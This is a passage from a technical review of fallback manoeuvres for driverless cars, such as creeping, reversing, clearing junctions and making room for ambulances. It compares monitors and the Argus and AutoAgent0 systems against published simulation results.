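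The closest published idea is to let a car "limp" to a better place with reduced capabilities. Kröger and Brettin discuss this for cars that have already stopped and passed a health check. A safer measure is to keep the car from entering a junction until there is room for it on the far side, though this doesn't help if that room fills up or a fault occurs halfway across.

### Reverse a short way

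A car could reverse when no forward manoeuvre passes the monitor's check. AutoAgent0 can back up in a straight line at up to 2 m/s for 3 s, or at most 6 m. In one simulated blockage, it tried to pass an obstacle on the right, failed, reversed to make room and then got past. CoSafe, the roadside system, left some deadlocks unresolved because it could not make cars reverse.

To reverse, the car needs as much verified clear space behind it as it would need in front, and sensors that can detect a small child close to the bumper. In AutoAgent0, the language model that chooses the manoeuvre receives images only from the front camera, so safe reversing depends on the separate detector and checks.

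Other cars may also be unprepared for a vehicle to reverse. The Munich group's prediction software assumes that none will, so a car using it could wait behind another without a plan for that vehicle rolling back.

### Make room for emergency vehicles

Crowded streets would need a policy triggered by a siren, flashing lights or an officer's instruction. Tandon and colleagues propose that cars recognise who has authority, plan a clear corridor for emergency vehicles and let emergency crews communicate with the cars directly.

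Stopping is sometimes enough to avoid a collision, but a stopped car can block other vehicles. In one simulated case, *Argus* stopped a car in time to avoid an emergency vehicle that ran a red light. In Austin in 2026, a stopped driverless car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting until responders moved the car.

The proof has to show that the emergency vehicle can get past and that the car won't hit anyone while moving aside, including people who have stepped back to the kerb. The car may have to break a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a stop line, so a monitor that enforces traffic law needs an exception for such cases. Someone could exploit that exception by impersonating an officer to make the car move.

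### Leave a hostile crowd

A car with a passenger inside could try to leave when people hit it or keep blocking its way, ideally after the passenger or remote staff have confirmed the danger. It needs the same clearance from these people as from any other pedestrians when creeping, so it can't drive towards anyone who is leaning on it.

The policy therefore has to work before the car is surrounded. When the car stops, it can leave enough space to steer around the vehicle in front, and if a crowd forms on one side, it can drive away on the other. Once people are on every side, it can only take measures that don't involve driving, such as locking the doors, sounding the horn and calling the police.

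The main hazard is that the software misjudges what people are doing. Someone banging on the bodywork may be warning that a person is trapped underneath, and driving off would drag that person, as happened in the Cruise crash. Tandon and colleagues also list a driverless car that drove away from police officers during a stop. Staying still after possible contact must therefore take priority over leaving.

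### Coordinate with other stopped cars

This policy applies when a car is waiting for another automated car that is itself waiting. For example, if several robotaxis are stuck in a dead end, the one nearest the exit has to leave first. Kröger and Brettin cite research on "concerted" manoeuvres, in which several vehicles cooperate to reach a minimal risk condition. CoSafe implements a form of coordination in simulation.

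Engineers have to prove that the cars' joint plans don't conflict and that each car still has its own fallback if a message is late or false. Coordination also lets one error affect every car at once.

### What braking and pulling over leave uncovered

The table compares the policies in ten invented situations. "Yes" means the policy avoids a collision and doesn't leave anyone in danger or blocked for long. The entries are judgements, not test results.

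| Situation | Brake in lane | Pull over | Further policy that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked truck ahead on a quiet street, free kerb | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| One camera fails, free kerb | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Pedestrian under the car after a collision | Yes, if the car stays still | No | Hold still |
| Person runs out from between vans, too close for the car to stop | No | No | Slow early |
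| People keep crossing in front of a waiting car | No | No | Creep |
| Minor fault in a junction, no free kerb | No | No | Clear the junction |
| Ambulance has to get past, no free kerb | No | No | Make room |
| Attackers in front, clear road behind | No | No | Reverse and leave |
| Two driverless cars face to face in a narrow street | No | No | Coordinate, then reverse |
| Attackers on all sides | No | No | None |

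If the fallback library contains only braking and pulling over, seven rows of the table have no policy. The further policies could fill six of these rows, and the remaining row requires human help.

Whether pulling over is a good fallback depends on where the car stops. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if the car hasn't analysed its surroundings.

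A monitor that checks only for collisions would miss most of these gaps, because it would count braking as a failure only when the person runs out from between the vans. The monitor also has to detect a problem early enough for a policy to solve it. Tsai and Hariri tested a monitor that checked only whether the mission was feasible at that moment. It detected faults in 41% of runs, but the car completed no more missions than without a monitor, because the intervention often came too late. This monitor triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, compared with five for the version that looked ahead.

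### Searching for gaps

Engineers could also look for gaps systematically. The parts of the following procedure exist, though nobody seems to have published the whole of it for a car's fallbacks:

1. Describe a family of situations with numbers, such as the car's speed and the positions of people nearby.
2. Search for a situation in which every policy fails, for example with the adaptive stress testing described earlier.
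3. Use an optimiser to look for any manoeuvre that would work there.
4. If there is one, turn it into a policy, verify it and add it. If there isn't, go back to the last moment when something would have worked and design a policy that acts by then.
5. Repeat with the larger library.

Suppose the library contains only braking. The search finds a case where a person steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, which needs 39.3 m to stop. Swerving needs only 23.3 m, so the engineers add a swerve. The next search finds the same case with vehicles in the lanes on both sides, where no manoeuvre works. The car could have stopped within 30 m from 17 m/s, so slowing down whenever the lanes on both sides are full would help where another emergency manoeuvre would not.

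### Does the search ever end?

In principle, the search for further policies can end if the engineers fix the list of variables and the range of each. Suppose that in every situation some manoeuvre works with a small margin to spare. That manoeuvre then also works in slightly different situations, so a finite number of manoeuvres is enough to cover the whole range.

That number may be enormous because every extra variable multiplies it, as with the grids for the viability kernel. A good policy covers many patches at once, so the library can be much smaller, but nobody knows in advance how small.

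On a real street, the list of variables isn't fixed. A power cut or a firework under the car adds one the engineers hadn't included, and they have to start the search again. Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons why a car might need an emergency stop, including a combination of events "beyond imagination". People also respond to new policies. If cars begin to creep through crowds, some pedestrians will learn not to move aside.

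High coverage in simulation is therefore limited evidence. Like test miles driven without a failure, a large random test that reveals no gap shows only that gaps are rare. Even that holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and the simulated people behave realistically. Zheng and colleagues note that sampling scenarios from data avoids some errors in hand-built models but creates a "coverage gap", since rare events may be missing from the sample.

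Driving software often does worse in unfamiliar scenes. Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark, pairs ordinary routes with versions that contain an unusual event. Seven driving models scored 16.3% lower on average on the unusual versions, according to Fail2Drive results cited in *AutoAgent0*.

### Argus: one fallback that finds its own way

If engineers can't list every situation in advance, the car could work out a recovery while driving. *Argus* (November 2025) takes a step in this direction, with a single fallback that plans a new path each time.

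Argus takes control when it repeatedly predicts a collision or a missed stop signal, or when the car has stood still for too long without a valid reason. It draws a curve to the next navigation point, marks obstacles on a grid and searches for a way around them. A standard car-following model sets the speed as if anyone the car might hit were a vehicle ahead. The planner regains control after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard.

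The researchers tested three driving systems on 220 short simulated routes. With Argus, the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 14–17% to 33–40%. Across all their tests, Argus prevented 64% of violations. By their count, 36% of takeovers were unnecessary, and Argus missed about 6% of violations. None of the systems completed any of the 20 longer routes, with or without Argus.

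The guarantee assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of how the car moves. But the car-following model uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², which is more than three times the example car's rate and well beyond what road tyres can deliver, so the guarantee against hitting a vehicle ahead would not apply unchanged to a real car.

### AutoAgent0: choosing and adjusting manoeuvres

AutoAgent0, from October 2026, has a library of 15 adjustable manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping, reversing and passing an obstacle in the next lane. When none of the planner's proposals passes its checks, the system does the following:

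1. A vision-language model looks at the front-camera images and chooses a manoeuvre.
2. Other software tries different speeds, distances and durations for it.
3. A rule-based checker scores the resulting trajectories and accepts the best one that passes.
4. If none passes, the model learns why and chooses again, up to three times in all.
5. If that also fails, the car brakes.

The researchers tested several versions on the 200 Fail2Drive routes, all using the same planner, SparseDriveV2. The versions in the last four rows of the table also use improved object detection and the checker.

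| Response when the planner's proposals fail | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Manoeuvre chosen by the model | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Full system, with adjusted manoeuvres and feedback | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The full system completed more routes than braking alone, but had almost three times as many collisions, so it could be the worse choice for a robotaxi in a crowd. In a smaller test on 34 routes, the checker's strictest setting eliminated collisions, but the car ran out of time on 12 routes instead of two.

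AutoAgent0's checks are also much weaker than a safety proof. They predict one path for each road user instead of everything that person might do, and usually cover only the next 1.5 s for vehicles and 3 s for pedestrians. If nothing else passes, the car brakes without checking that braking will work. The monitors described earlier avoid this by always keeping a verified plan ready.

Response time is another problem. Requests to the default model took a median of 4.7 s, and a car at 8 m/s travels about 38 m in that time. The simulator paused during these requests, so the results don't show whether the system could recover in real traffic.

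Zheng and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses AI models to anticipate failures and generate new fallback plans. The proof by induction holds however the plans are produced, so a guarantee doesn't require a fixed library. A car could therefore use an AI model to suggest recoveries while a verified stop remains available. AutoAgent0 doesn't yet do this. It has a fixed library of 15 manoeuvres, and its developers leave the discovery of new ones to future work.

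### The case for a small library

Adding a policy never shrinks the certified region, but it gives the car another option that it could choose by mistake. In the AutoAgent0 tests, cars that chose manoeuvres at random had four times as many collisions as cars that simply braked, and completed slightly fewer routes. Even with only two possible responses after a collision, Cruise's software chose the wrong one.

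Rarely needed policies are especially risky because even a low error rate can make most uses of them wrong. For example, a car that wrongly tries to leave a crowd could injure someone.

The number of priority rules also grows quickly as policies are added. With four policies, engineers may have to decide which policy takes precedence in each of six pairs. Adding all eight further policies makes 12 policies and 66 pairs. Some policies conflict directly, such as staying still when a person may be under the car and moving aside for an ambulance.

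A person could make the choice instead. Kröger and Brettin report that under German rules, a remote supervisor can accept a manoeuvre that the stopped car proposes or select one of several. But they expect errors when someone who has had little to do must suddenly understand a complicated scene. Requests for remote help can also pile up, as they did during the blackout in San Francisco.

Engineers can get much of the benefit without adding eight choices. A speed limit on the planner can make the car slow early. Another rule can let it enter a junction only when there is space beyond, and a condition on releasing the brakes can keep it still after contact. None of these rules requires the car to choose between manoeuvres in an emergency.

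The further policies would add only two new movements, creeping and reversing. Making room for an ambulance, leaving a crowd and untangling a queue of robotaxis mostly combine these two with ordinary steering. Engineers can verify both movements at walking pace, where the car stops within a metre. The decision to use them is harder to verify because it depends on recognising an ambulance, an attack or a person under the car.
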